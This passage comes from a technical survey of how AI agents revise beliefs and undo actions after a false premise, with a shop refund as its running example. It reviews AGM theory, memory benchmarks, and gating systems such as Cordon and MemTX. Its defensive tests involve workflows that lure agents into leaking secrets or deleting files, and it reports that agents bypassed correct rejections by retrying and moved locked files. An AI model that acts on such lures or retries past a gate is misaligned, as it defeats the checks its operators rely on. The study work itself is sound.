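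| Situation the agent now also considers possible | What it believes after giving up P | What it believes about the carrier after adding ¬P |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel is safe and the carrier loses parcels | L | It loses parcels |
| The parcel is safe and the carrier doesn't lose parcels | L is true exactly when P is | It doesn't lose parcels |
| Both of these | If P, then L | No opinion |

All three options satisfy all six postulates. As before, the right one depends on where the agent got L. An agent that inferred L from parcel 17 should end up with no opinion about it, while one that read L in last year's table should keep it. The middle option would be a mistake for either agent, because one safe parcel does not show that a carrier never loses any.

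AGM handles the choice with an *entrenchment* ordering, which ranks beliefs by how reluctant the agent is to give them up. The ranking has to respect logic. For instance, a belief that follows from another must rank at least as high, because the agent can't give up the consequence and keep the belief that implies it. When the agent gives up P, it keeps another belief L only if "P or L" ranks above P.

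P is logically equivalent to "P or L" and "P or not L" taken together, so it has the same rank as the lower of the two. If "P or L" ranks higher than "P or not L", the agent keeps L, as in the table's first row. If it ranks lower, the second row applies, and if the two rank equally, the third does. The ranking therefore contains information about the source of L that the beliefs lack.

Someone still has to supply the ranking, and Almeida and Casals note that the theory gives little guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts. A team that can't explain why its agent believed L will probably struggle to rank "P or L" against "P or not L". Almeida and Casals also note that exact revision is intractable in the worst case.

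The postulates don't even guarantee a small change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a revision method that satisfies all the postulates but discards all old beliefs whenever new information contradicts any one of them. With this method, the shop's agent could forget the carrier's notice and the other customer's address when it learns that parcel 17 is safe, which is an extreme case of over-invalidation. Later theorists added conditions that protect beliefs unrelated to the new information.

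### The dispute over recovery

Recovery is the most disputed of the postulates. In one well-known counterexample, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then says that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source reports that Cleopatra had a child. According to recovery, the reader should believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although the novel was the only source for either.

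The same thing could happen in the shop. Suppose the agent had misread the page as saying that parcel 17 was stolen, and so believed that it was lost. When the agent gives up the belief that the parcel was lost, it must also give up the belief that it was stolen. If the parcel then falls off a van and the carrier reports it lost, recovery would restore the belief that it was stolen, and the agent might report a crime that never happened.

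Dropping recovery has proved difficult. The best-known alternative, *severe withdrawal*, oddly makes any two beliefs interfere with each other. If someone believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, giving up at least one of these beliefs would force her to lose the other too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, nobody has yet found a plausible contraction without recovery for logically closed sets of beliefs.

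The dispute matters less once the shop knows that P is false, because recovery preserves statements of the form "if P, then something else", and these all follow trivially from ¬P. The dispute matters most when the shop has lost its evidence for P and is still waiting to hear about the parcel.

### Do beliefs need stored reasons?

Truth maintenance systems implement the *foundations* theory, on which an agent should hold a belief only while it has a satisfactory reason for it. On the rival *coherence* theory, which Harman and Gärdenfors defended, a belief needs no such reason. The agent may keep a belief as long as it fits with the others, and should change as little as possible when it must give one up. Harman held that a person may go on believing something "in the absence of a special reason not to".

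Harman's psychological evidence is a weak guide to building software. Doyle replied that a program can be useful without reasoning as people do, and that people might prefer one that reasons better than they do. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, notes that Harman repeatedly argues that one of two methods must be the rational one because the other is too hard. But what is too hard depends on who has to do it. A harness can log every page an agent opens, even though a person can't write down the source of every belief.

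It is also doubtful that people should keep beliefs whose evidence has been discredited. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) argues that doing so is irrational even under the coherence theory, because learning that the evidence was worthless undermines the belief. This defence of coherence is plausible, but it requires the believer to remember which belief the bad evidence supported. An agent that has forgotten that L came from parcel 17 has no special reason to doubt L when P fails.

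Doyle pointed out that Gärdenfors had not analysed how much computation either method needs. When reasons have no out-lists, a truth maintenance system's running time grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs its reasons mention. With out-lists, the time can grow exponentially, but so can the time for revision by an entrenchment ordering, even if the ordering never changes. Doyle was defending his own invention, though he admitted that he had no precise figure for the time needed to update an ordering.

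Gärdenfors had also suggested that stored reasons are superfluous, because they can be recovered from an entrenchment ordering. On one definition he considered, a belief is a reason for another if giving up the first always means giving up the second. Doyle objected that this definition fails when a belief has two independent reasons. The shop's decision to move the 40 orders has two such reasons, L and the carrier's notice. The agent would still favour the move if it gave up either one alone, so by this definition neither counts as a reason.

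Doyle also showed how to imitate Harman's conservatism with justifications, by giving each belief a default reason that holds unless someone directly challenges the belief. Two years later, *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* proved that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. For someone building an agent, the choice is therefore mainly about convenience, and recording "the agent concluded this from that page" seems easier than ranking every belief against every other.

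### Belief bases as a middle course

Sven Ove Hansson and others developed a compromise in which the agent stores a *belief base*, a limited set of beliefs that it holds in their own right. Its other beliefs follow from the base and disappear automatically if the base no longer implies them. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) argues that even coherentists need to separate derived beliefs from the rest. It also argues that the usual reading of AGM as a coherence theory is untenable because a logically closed set blurs this distinction.

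With belief bases, the two agents that disagree about L no longer look the same:

| | Agent that inferred L from parcel 17 | Agent that read last year's table |
|---|---|---|
| Base on Monday | P; "if P, then L" | P; L |
| Beliefs that follow | P and L | P and L |
| Base after giving up P | "If P, then L" | L |
| Does it still believe L? | No | Yes |

Both results are correct, and neither agent needed a ranking. Contraction of a belief base doesn't satisfy the recovery postulate either, so a later report that the parcel is lost wouldn't restore the beliefs about the theft.

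The first agent gets the right answer only because it stored the rule "if P, then L", which is much like a justification, instead of L itself. If a program saves each conclusion as a separate note, as agent memories often do, the conclusion stays in the base even after its premise fails. A belief base needs less bookkeeping than a full network of justifications, but when the agent stores a belief, it has to record whether it observed or inferred it.

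### False all along, or no longer true

So far, the news about P has concerned whether it was true on Monday. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1991), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, distinguished this case from news that the world has changed. They reserved *revision* for correcting a belief about a fixed situation and used *update* for changing beliefs to match a new situation.

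Suppose the shop knows that exactly one of two parcels, 17 and 18, is in the depot. If it then learns that parcel 17 was there, it can conclude that parcel 18 wasn't. If it learns instead that a driver has since brought parcel 17 to the depot, it can conclude nothing about parcel 18, which may have been there from the start. The shop can keep these cases apart by attaching a time to every belief. Revision then adds "parcel 17 was in the depot on Monday", and update adds "parcel 17 is in the depot on Tuesday".

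The distinction affects what the shop should do about its earlier actions:

| | The parcel was never lost | The parcel was lost on Monday and turned up on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | The shop never owed it | The shop owed it on Monday |
| Email | False when sent, so the shop should admit a mistake | True when sent, so the shop should send the good news |
| Note that this carrier loses parcels | Loses its support | Keeps its support |
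| Colleague's claim against the carrier | Groundless from the start | Justified when filed |
| Other pages the agent read that day | Worth checking again | No new reason to check |
| Replacement | Cancel by Wednesday | Cancel by Wednesday |

Some repairs are the same in both columns, so a planner that uses only Tuesday's situation would get them right either way. It would have more trouble with the email and the claim, because what the shop should say in them depends on what was true on Monday.

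An agent that only updates will treat its own mistakes as changes in the world. If it hears that parcel 17 is safe, it will conclude that the parcel was lost and has been found, and it will keep the note about the carrier. *A knowledge based framework for belief change* (1994) finds that Katsuno and Mendelzon's version of update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. It is also often unclear from the news whether the agent was wrong or the world changed. A depot scan from Monday afternoon would show that the agent was wrong, but a scan from Tuesday morning would be consistent with either explanation.

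### Which actions really happened

Replanning assumes the agent knows the present state, including the results of its own actions. In 2012, James Delgrande and Hector Levesque extended belief revision to agents that can carry out the wrong action without noticing, such as pressing the wrong button. Such an agent ranks the possible courses of events by plausibility and retains the less plausible ones. If a later observation contradicts the course it believed, it switches to the most plausible course that fits the observation.

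In the shop example, a successful refund might rank as the most plausible course of events, above a rejected payment and a payment to the wrong customer. If the bank statement shows no payment, the agent should reconsider what happened on Monday rather than just conclude that the money has come back, and it should drop its plan to collect 240 euros. But this works only if the agent's designer considered that a payment could be rejected.

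### What the theory leaves to the planner

AGM, like a truth maintenance system, changes only beliefs. Its postulates don't cover whether to collect the money, what a cancellation costs or how to word an apology. The answers depend on goals and prices, which a planner needs as input.

The planner also repairs only what conflicts with the agent's goals. In the ideal case at the start of this section, those goals covered the customer's money and information. If they did not also include "our staff make no unfounded claims", the planner might leave the colleague's claim uncorrected. Tracing what depended on P would have led to the claim even if nobody had anticipated it. But a planner can find problems that the trace would miss, such as an order that went wrong for some other reason.

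The agent shouldn't replan everything either. Doyle and Wellman argued in 1990 that an agent should find and revise the affected parts of a large plan only if it expects more benefit from doing so than from carrying on with the original plan. The replacement order clearly passes this test, but reconsidering 40 bookings one by one probably doesn't when the old route is closed anyway.

### How well language models revise unaided

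A language model has no explicit belief set or entrenchment ordering, and developers mostly rely on it to read new information and act accordingly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios in which something a user says makes an earlier statement out of date without contradicting it. In some, both statements concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others, a change to one fact affects another. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, and the assistant should realise that a cycling route is no longer useful.

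The researchers placed the two statements among unrelated conversations, up to 150,000 tokens in all, and asked three kinds of question. These are the shares of acceptable answers from the best plain model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from CUPMem, a memory system that the researchers built:

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, propagated | CUPMem, same fact | CUPMem, propagated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
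| "Does the user still cycle to work?" | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| "Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance?" | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| "Can you suggest a commute for this week?" | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2%, and the other plain models did much worse, with GPT-5.4 at 15.7%. Newer models may do better. Models that could identify a belief as out of date often accepted the same belief when a question presupposed it. In the shop, a colleague who asks on Wednesday, "When will the replacement for the lost parcel arrive?" could lead the agent to accept P again.

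Existing memory systems helped little. The best of them, LightMem, found the outdated note in 60.5% of cases when it searched for notes related to the new evidence, but it marked only 3.3% of those notes for a change. When new evidence arrives, CUPMem has a model decide whether each related note should stay, be replaced, or count as stale or unknown, and it passes on only the valid notes. This raised the overall score of GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, from 8.7% to 68.0%. But CUPMem did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro when a task depended on the change and the question didn't mention it, as is usual for an agent at work.

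In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) looked more closely at what happens when an agent's own notes go out of date. Their agents had to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. From time to time, a background job toggled one file's lock and announced which file had changed, but not whether it was now locked. The agents could always work this out from the history they could see. The researchers tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and varied whether the agent reasoned in writing before each command and whether it could see its earlier reasoning.

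Fresh reasoning made a bigger difference than keeping the earlier reasoning. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file without fresh reasoning, and in 1.4–2.3% with it. Keeping the earlier reasoning as well added little in short runs but helped in runs twice as long.

Old notes could also cause errors. In 75 cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and the job then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 10 cases when it couldn't see its notes and in 31 when it could. With fresh reasoning and its notes visible, it still did so in 21. Many of the remaining errors seemed to come from confusing one announcement with an earlier one. In a repeat of the test, numbering the announcements reduced errors from 26 to 13.

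Both studies concern belief update, because the old beliefs were true when the agent formed them. A premise that was false all along may be harder to correct, since the agent must also reconsider what it concluded in the meantime. The lock task was also tiny, and much larger models might handle it without trouble.

One of its results bears on the idea that an agent needs to know only the present state. Mouseli and Moayedi gave the models an accurate table of every file's lock and location just before the next command, with no chance to reason. Qwen3-8B still broke the rule in 32% of its attempts, compared with 49% without the table and 6% when it used its own reasoning. It often moved a file that the table listed as locked.

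## Delaying effects until their premises are confirmed

All the repairs so far start after the agent has acted. On Monday the agent could instead have prepared the refund, the replacement order and the email and left them in a queue. When the shop learned on Tuesday that P was false, it could have deleted all three without help from the customer or the supplier. It wouldn't have had to recover 240 euros, pay a cancellation fee or apologise.

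The main argument for delay is that if the premise proves false, there is no effect to undo. This argument is strongest for irreversible effects, such as an email the customer has read, because the other approaches can do little about them.

### The output commit problem

Engineers of fault-tolerant computers faced a version of this problem in the 1980s. After a crash, a program can return to its latest checkpoint, but a printer can't unprint a character and a cash machine can't take back banknotes it has dispensed. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues treat such devices as an "outside world process", which exchanges messages with the system but can't roll back.

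Suppose a cash machine pays out 100 euros and its program crashes before saving anything. The program restarts from a checkpoint in which the withdrawal never happened, so the customer has the cash and the bank has no record of it. To prevent this, the system must make sure it can recover the state behind any output, whatever fails later, before it sends that output. This is the *output commit problem*. The machine can solve it by saving its state before paying out. Elnozahy and colleagues measure how long the output has to wait and how much the extra work slows the program down.

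These engineers consider a state safe if the system can recover it. The shop also needs P to be true, because P is part of the state behind the refund. Three systems from 2026 adapt the idea to agents. Atomix delays effects until earlier work has finished, Cordon until the whole task has been checked, and MemTX until the agent's notes have passed certain tests.

### Atomix: waiting for earlier work

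When several agents share data, one of them may act on a value that another is about to change. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, group the tool calls that belong together into a transaction, which then goes through five steps:

1. *Run or hold.* For each tool, a developer writes about 17 lines of code that specify what a call reads, what it may change and what kind of effect it has. Reversible actions, such as a hotel booking, run at once. Atomix holds irreversible ones, such as emails and money transfers, and tells the agent that they are queued.
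2. *Seal.* When every call has returned, the program that coordinates the agents closes the transaction, and nothing more can join it.
3. *Wait.* Each transaction has a number, and each resource, such as order 17, has a *frontier*. The frontier rises to e only when every transaction numbered below e that touches the resource has finished. Transaction e can settle only if frontier(r) ≥ e for every resource r that it read or may change.
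4. *Check the reads.* If something the transaction read has changed in the meantime, Atomix aborts the transaction and schedules a new attempt.
5. *Settle.* If the transaction commits, Atomix sends the held emails. If it aborts, Atomix discards them and compensates for the reversible actions in reverse order.

Recording reads lets Atomix detect that a premise has changed. Suppose the refund is transaction 8, and it read the status "lost" while a colleague was correcting that status in transaction 7. The refund has to wait for transaction 7, and Atomix then detects that the status has changed and aborts the refund. A system that recorded only writes would not detect the conflict, because the refund doesn't change the status.

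Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should never have gone out, because the transaction behind each one later failed or became out of date:

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation, as in a saga | 400 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly classified | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method delivered all 500 valid emails. Two older methods sent no invalid ones either, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of code per tool.

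Atomix stood out less at recovering from faults. In customer-service tasks where each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, it finished 57% of tasks cleanly, against 53% for checkpoint and replay, a statistical tie. The other methods finished 0–7% cleanly.

Atomix added a delay of only about 7 microseconds per step, and agents working on different orders didn't wait for each other. But Atomix waits only for other programs to finish, which takes much less time than waiting for news about a parcel.

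### Cordon: checking the whole task

Steps that are each routine can cause harm together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to the on-call staff. That message could leak the key.

Cordon therefore makes nothing final until it has checked the task as a whole. File changes go into *shadow state*, a private copy that only the agent can read. Outward actions go into an *effect outbox*, with their destination, content and required permission. As the agent works, Cordon records which results, changes and messages derive from which earlier results. It then compares all of this with the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the system's policy. If the task passes, Cordon applies the file changes and sends the queued messages; otherwise, it discards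 both. It can also hold a single action until a person approves it.

The researchers built 45 workflows that lead an agent to do something forbidden, such as leaking a secret or deleting a large number of files. Without protection, the forbidden effect occurred in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products and research stopped 14, detected five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. Since the researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, the result is good evidence that the mechanism works but weak evidence about risks nobody has listed. On ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

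Discarding the shadow state also rolls back changes cleanly. It took about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume correctly in all 15 trials. Resetting and cleaning the folder with Git worked in 12 trials and failed in the other three because Git didn't restore some file permissions.

The shop could add a rule that the agent's reading of a web page isn't enough to justify a payment. Cordon could then trace the refund to the carrier's page and hold the payment, but someone would have to think of the rule before Monday.

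*Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies similar discipline to smaller units of work. In its main example, a data analysis agent passes on the effects of each cycle only after validating them.

### MemTX: writing a note without committing to it

In many memory systems, other agents can act on a note as soon as one agent has saved it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, separate writing a note from *committing* a belief. Their example is close to the shop's: a support agent looks up order 841 and notes that it qualifies for a refund. The note is *tentative* at first, and it has to pass four checks before MemTX commits it:

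1. *Evidence.* The agent's confidence must be at least 0.6. MemTX waives this if the source has an authority of at least 0.9, as users and highly trusted tools do.
2. *Time.* The note must be valid at the present moment.
3. *Conflict.* Another note may give a different value for the same property of the same thing. If that value arrived after the agent began its transaction, the agent's note is out of date and fails. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to the user.
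4. *Stability.* The note must not derive from anything that is awaiting withdrawal.

Before every irreversible tool call, a gate checks for tentative notes that have appeared since the transaction began, including the agent's own. If there are any, it blocks the call, and the agent has to commit or abandon its notes and try again. The gate doesn't check whether a note is relevant to the call, so a tentative note about parcel 17 could delay another customer's refund.

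When the developer has marked a transaction as having outside effects, the gate also requires at least one note with the status *action-safe*. A note can get this status only by passing the checks in such a transaction. The required note doesn't have to concern the action either.

### How MemTX repairs a retracted belief

Some false beliefs will pass these checks, so MemTX also has a repair procedure. When someone retracts a committed note, MemTX follows its stored links to everything derived from it:

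| What MemTX finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| A belief | Revokes it |
| A summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | Quarantines it, so that the agent can rebuild it from sources that are still valid |
| A reversible tool action | Logs a compensation |
| An irreversible tool action | Logs it as a leaked effect |

If the agent had stored P and linked its actions to it, MemTX would revoke P and the note that this carrier loses parcels. It would log a compensation for A1 and list the refund and the email as leaked. That would give the shop most of its list for Tuesday, but staff or another program would still have to do the work, because MemTX only records that a compensation is due.

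The procedure has other limits. MemTX can't follow a link that the agent never recorded. It classifies each tool permanently as reversible or irreversible, but the shop can cancel A3 only until Wednesday. It also revokes all beliefs derived from the retracted one, even those with independent support. If the agent had linked its decision about the 40 orders to P, MemTX would revoke that decision despite the carrier's notice.

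### What the tests of MemTX cover

In a small-scale test, Li and colleagues checked the program's rules in all 5,530,160 distinct states that the system could reach with up to four notes, three simultaneous transactions and ten steps. The gate never let through a call that it should have blocked, and no retraction missed a recorded descendant. They also ran 10,000 random sequences. The checks exposed a bug in which aborting a transaction failed to withdraw everything derived from it.

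The exhaustive check doesn't cover larger memories or longer sequences, and it used only two of the four risk levels and two of the six record types. More importantly, it tests only bookkeeping, so it can't show that a committed belief is true, that the agent declared all its sources or that anyone carried out a compensation.

The researchers then tested MemTX with five language models on 90 cases. Sixty were traps, such as a false tool result or an update that arrived too late, and 30 were legitimate tasks that a system would fail if it simply blocked everything. A harder set of 56 cases combined several problems. These are the success rates, compared with the best of eight other systems for each model:

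| Model | MemTX, 90 cases | Best other system | MemTX, 56 harder cases | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 82% | 88% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81% | 68% | 52% | 45% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94% | 83% | 89% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 81% | 91% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 93% | 77% |

In 24 further refund scenarios, MemTX was the only system that never allowed an irreversible action based on a wrong value. But the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, and the other systems were their own versions of published designs, including Cordon. The tests also used only the weaker form of the gate.

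When the researchers replayed the harder cases from a script, without a model, MemTX failed six. In four of them, a false tool result led to an irreversible action before there was any commit for the gate to inspect. The shop's agent could easily fail the same way by reading the carrier's page and sending the refund in its next step, without saving P.

Agents also bypassed correct rejections by retrying. A new transaction starts from a fresh view of the memory, so a write that had been too late no longer looked late. With three of the five models, no system stopped these writes.

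### Holding the refund, the replacement and the email

Suppose the shop holds A2, A3 and A4 until a depot scan or an employee confirms that the parcel is lost, and that this takes a day:

| Action | If the parcel is safe | If the parcel really is lost |
|---|---|---|
| A2: refund 240 euros | The shop deletes the request and has nothing to collect | The customer waits a day longer for the money |
| A3: order a replacement | The shop deletes the order and saves the 10-euro fee | The replacement arrives a day later, or the item sells out |
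| A4: email the customer | The shop deletes the draft | The customer hears a day later |

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is wrong. Let q be the share of its loss reports that are false, c the cost of acting on a false one, d the cost of delaying a true one and a the cost of checking a report. If the check catches every false report, delay pays when

q·c > (1 − q)·d + a.

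Suppose a day's delay costs the shop 1 euro in goodwill and a check costs 2 euros of staff time. If the shop can reverse everything for 10 euros, delay pays only if more than 27% of reports are false. If customers tend to keep the refund, a false report costs 250 euros, and delay pays if more than about 1.2% are false. So there is little reason to delay actions that are cheap to reverse. The email is a good one to delay, because waiting does little harm and no repair can recall it. The case for delaying the replacement is weaker, because the shop can order it at once and still cancel on Tuesday. Atomix would also treat the replacement as a purchase that is reversible at a cost.

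Human approval can be the largest part of the price. Chen and colleagues measured the time per task in their 45 workflows, including the wait for approval:

| Policy | Average time per task | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.6 seconds | 0 |
| Approve every request | 31.4 seconds | 45 |
| Reject risky requests | 23.6 seconds | 36 |
| Mixed | 31.1 seconds | 40 |

Rejecting requests saved time because it ended some tasks early. Approving them all added 22.7% to the time per task, or just under six seconds. An employee who has to open the carrier's website and look for a parcel will take much longer, and one who gets dozens of requests a day may stop looking.

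A strict gate can also block legitimate work. When Li and colleagues applied the stricter form to every transaction, MemTX solved 13 to 17 fewer of the 56 harder cases, because the memory didn't yet contain any action-safe notes. The loss almost disappeared once the existing notes had gone through the full process. A shop that installs such a gate can therefore expect unnecessary refusals to be most frequent at first.

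Holding an action can create a new false premise. If the agent treats a queued refund as sent, it may tell the customer that the money is on its way. Some actions are also hard to hold because the agent needs their results, such as a booking number, for its next step.

### When nobody doubts the premise

The most serious objection to all three systems is that a gate stops an effect only when someone or something has raised a doubt about its premises. On Monday the agent was sure that parcel 17 was lost. If it had saved P with a confidence of 0.9, P would have passed MemTX's evidence check. There was no conflicting note and no pending withdrawal, so MemTX would have committed P and opened the gate. Atomix would also have let the effect through, because no earlier work was unfinished and none of the data had changed. Cordon would have needed a rule about web pages and payments to stop it.

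The experiments support this objection. Mohammadi and colleagues gave Atomix 22 transactions that were technically in order but wrong in content, and it committed all of them. The confidence check in MemTX contributed almost nothing to safety. Removing it did not change the success rate in scripted tests, and raising its threshold above 0.6 began to block legitimate work.

*Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery* (Lowell, Chandra and Chen, 2000) reports a related problem in ordinary software. To solve the output commit problem, a program has to save its state before it shows the user anything. But if an undetected error has already damaged that state, the program saves the damage too, and after a crash it restarts from the damaged state and crashes again.

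They planted bugs in a text editor and a database and examined about 350 crashes of each. In 37% of the editor's crashes and 33% of the database's, the program had saved its state after the error occurred. They estimated that the two goals conflict in about 90% of application failures, using Chandra and Chen's earlier figures from three other programs on how many bugs recur on every run. They warned against generalising from two programs.

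After a crash, the user at least knows that something is wrong. In another 7–9% of runs, the program produced incorrect output without crashing, which is closer to what happened in the shop.

### Waiting periods and second sources

Defenders of delay can reply that the shop can hold every refund for a lost parcel for a day, or require a second source for each one, however confident the agent is. Lowell and colleagues recommend similar precautions for ordinary programs: checking for errors just before saving, saving less often, and comparing the results of independent copies. Atomix lets developers add their own check just before a transaction commits. With such a check, it committed none of the 22 wrong transactions.

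A second source helps only if it can be right when the first is wrong. If the agent misreads one page in 50 and the carrier's scans are wrong equally often but independently, both will be wrong about once in 2,500 cases. The same model reading the same page again may well make the same mistake. Human approval has this weakness too when the request contains only the agent's conclusion. "Refund 240 euros for lost parcel 17" looks reasonable even if the parcel isn't lost, so the request should include the carrier's page.

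The program also has to detect that two sources disagree. MemTX's conflict check compares values only for the same property, so it would find no conflict if the agent saved "lost" as the parcel's status and the scanner saved "depot" as its location.

A waiting period works without anyone spotting a contradiction in advance, but it has to last until the contradicting evidence arrives. In Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, that typically took several steps, so holding an action for only a step or two would often achieve nothing. The shop could look up how long its past false reports took to come to light. If most surfaced within a day, a one-day hold would have caught P. Customers are unlikely to accept a delay long enough to catch a parcel that turns up after three weeks.

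## Can an agent record what its actions depended on?

Some false premises will go undetected until after any waiting period, so the shop will still need to trace what rested on them. Truth maintenance systems, a group of compensations for P and MemTX's repair procedure all do this by following links that someone must have recorded first. Supporters of dependency tracking argue that an agent can record them as it works, with a reasonable amount of extra work. Sceptics reply that a language model's real reasons are spread across its whole context, that many go unstated, and that the stated ones may be inaccurate.

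There are three ways to get the links, and they would produce different things for the shop's refund:

| How the shop gets the link | Who supplies it | What it would probably contain for A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logged by the runtime | The harness, as it runs each tool | The agent opened the carrier's page and later sent a refund |
| Written down when the agent reaches the conclusion | The agent, or a model that maintains its memory | The refund rests on P, and P rests on the carrier's page |
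| Inferred afterwards | A model that reads the history | The refund probably rested on P |

### Following known links is the easy part

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that stores what each claim in a conversation rests on. To test how well it traces the effects of a withdrawn claim, the researchers gave it the correct links for 64 scenarios. Following every chain of links to its end produced exactly the right list of affected steps in all 64, while stopping after one link did so in only 13. Each search took less than half a microsecond, even in a conversation of 2,000 turns.

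A language model can also do this if it is given the links. GPT-4o got all 64 scenarios right when given only the relevant chain, about 550 tokens long. When given the full outline of 51,000 tokens, it got 61 right and listed one extra step in each of the other three.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, also started from links that the benchmark supplied. Each of their 100 cases has the same chain, in which one memory supports a second, which the agent used in a third. Their system found every affected memory, but they point out that this shows only that the program follows links correctly. Tracing the links made little difference to the agent's answers. The system made 3 errors in 300 questions with tracing and 11 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Each case had only six old memories, so the model usually received the new evidence even without tracing.

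They leave the test they consider decisive to future work. It would compare correct links with model-produced links and deliberately corrupted links.

### What the harness can log

The harness can record every tool call without asking the model anything. A program can then link the calls by looking for values from one call's output that reappear in a later call. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) describes a strict version that links an earlier output to a later call only if the call contains a web address, full file path, file name, hash or unique identifier that matches that output and no other.

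Such a link is reliable evidence of where a value came from. It would work well for Gupta's files, because each move command contained the path of the folder that didn't exist. It would work less well for the refund. The call to the payment service might contain only an order identifier and an amount, both from the shop's database, so the program would link the refund to the database lookup and not to the carrier's page, which was the reason for the refund.

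A harness could instead log more broadly and treat everything the agent had read as a possible reason, but then almost every later action would count as affected, as with read logs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, notes that coarse records are easier to collect but may miss the memory item that caused an error. It recommends recording the source of each argument in a tool call. For the refund, even that would show only where the 240 euros and the order number came from, not why the agent decided to pay.

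### Tether: writing the link down at the time

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, make the best case so far for recording the links between conclusions and the facts they rest on as the agent works. They argue that an agent usually has those facts in view when it reaches a conclusion, but by the time one of them proves false, the conclusion may be long out of view and the new information may not mention it.

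In one example, a user pastes a list of components showing that a software library uses a model signed with a particular security key. The agent checks all three, and they pass. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent's memory contains a record that the library passed, which was true when the agent wrote it. A search for the library finds this record but nothing about the key.

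A more intelligent model wouldn't solve this. If the records the agent retrieves don't mention the key, it sees the same text whether or not the key has been revoked, so it has to make the same decision in both cases. That decision will be wrong in one of them, because the agent should publish the library only if the key is still valid. To get both cases right, the agent would have to check again, which its memory was supposed to make unnecessary.

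Their system, Tether, adds one field to each stored verdict, called *derived_from*. It lists the exact versions of the objects that the verdict rests on. After each session, a model updates the memory and fills in this field from the conversation and the old records it has retrieved. The rule behind the links is that a version v passes only if its own check still stands and everything it rests on passes too:

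pass(v) = own(v) ∧ pass(u₁) ∧ ... ∧ pass(uₙ),

where u₁ to uₙ are the versions v rests on. Whenever the agent reads its memory, an ordinary program applies this rule:

1. It marks a version as bad if its latest verdict is a failure or unsettled, or if the memory mentions a newer version of the same object.
2. It follows the links from each passing verdict through the whole memory, including records the agent won't see.
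3. If the links lead to a bad version, it shows the verdict to the agent as unsettled. The stored record doesn't change.

The agent sees only that the library's verdict is unsettled, never the links, so it checks the library again. The program's search takes about 0.07 milliseconds and doesn't use a model. Filling in the field made memory updates use 21% more tokens.

### What happened on FALLOUT

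To test Tether, Wang and colleagues built FALLOUT, a generator of long simulated work histories. The objects in these histories are software components, research results or manufactured parts. Each failure comes at least five sessions after the verdicts it undermines, and any notice names only the object that failed. The agent can check any object, but each check has a cost, and the checking tool doesn't give reasons. The main test had 60 histories and 720 requests, which asked the agent to publish 2,903 objects in all. An OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, played every role.

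The table covers objects that were failing because of something they rested on. The comparison includes three published memory systems: Mem0, A-Mem and Graphiti.

| Memory | Failing objects published | Checks per object, over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts without links | 62% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 9% | 0.86 |
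| Graphiti | 9% | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, with all old verdicts withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

The 0.3% is 4 of 1,364 objects, compared with 844 for the memory without links. That memory is otherwise the same as Tether, so the links account for nearly all of the difference. Withdrawing every old verdict is just as safe, but it requires about a third more checks because the agent also has to recheck everything the failure didn't affect.

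Seeing the evidence didn't reliably help the agent either. Without links, it relied on an outdated verdict for 975 failing objects. In 318 of these cases, the records in view mentioned the object that had failed, yet the agent still published 199 of the objects. It published 645 of the other 657, where the records in view didn't mention the failed object.

The model recorded 2,574 of the 2,578 true links, or 99.8%, and only one of the links it recorded was false. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, recorded about 93%, and the agent using it published 30% of the failing objects. About half of those errors involved a missing link. In the rest, the model hadn't recorded the original failure, so there was nothing to trace.

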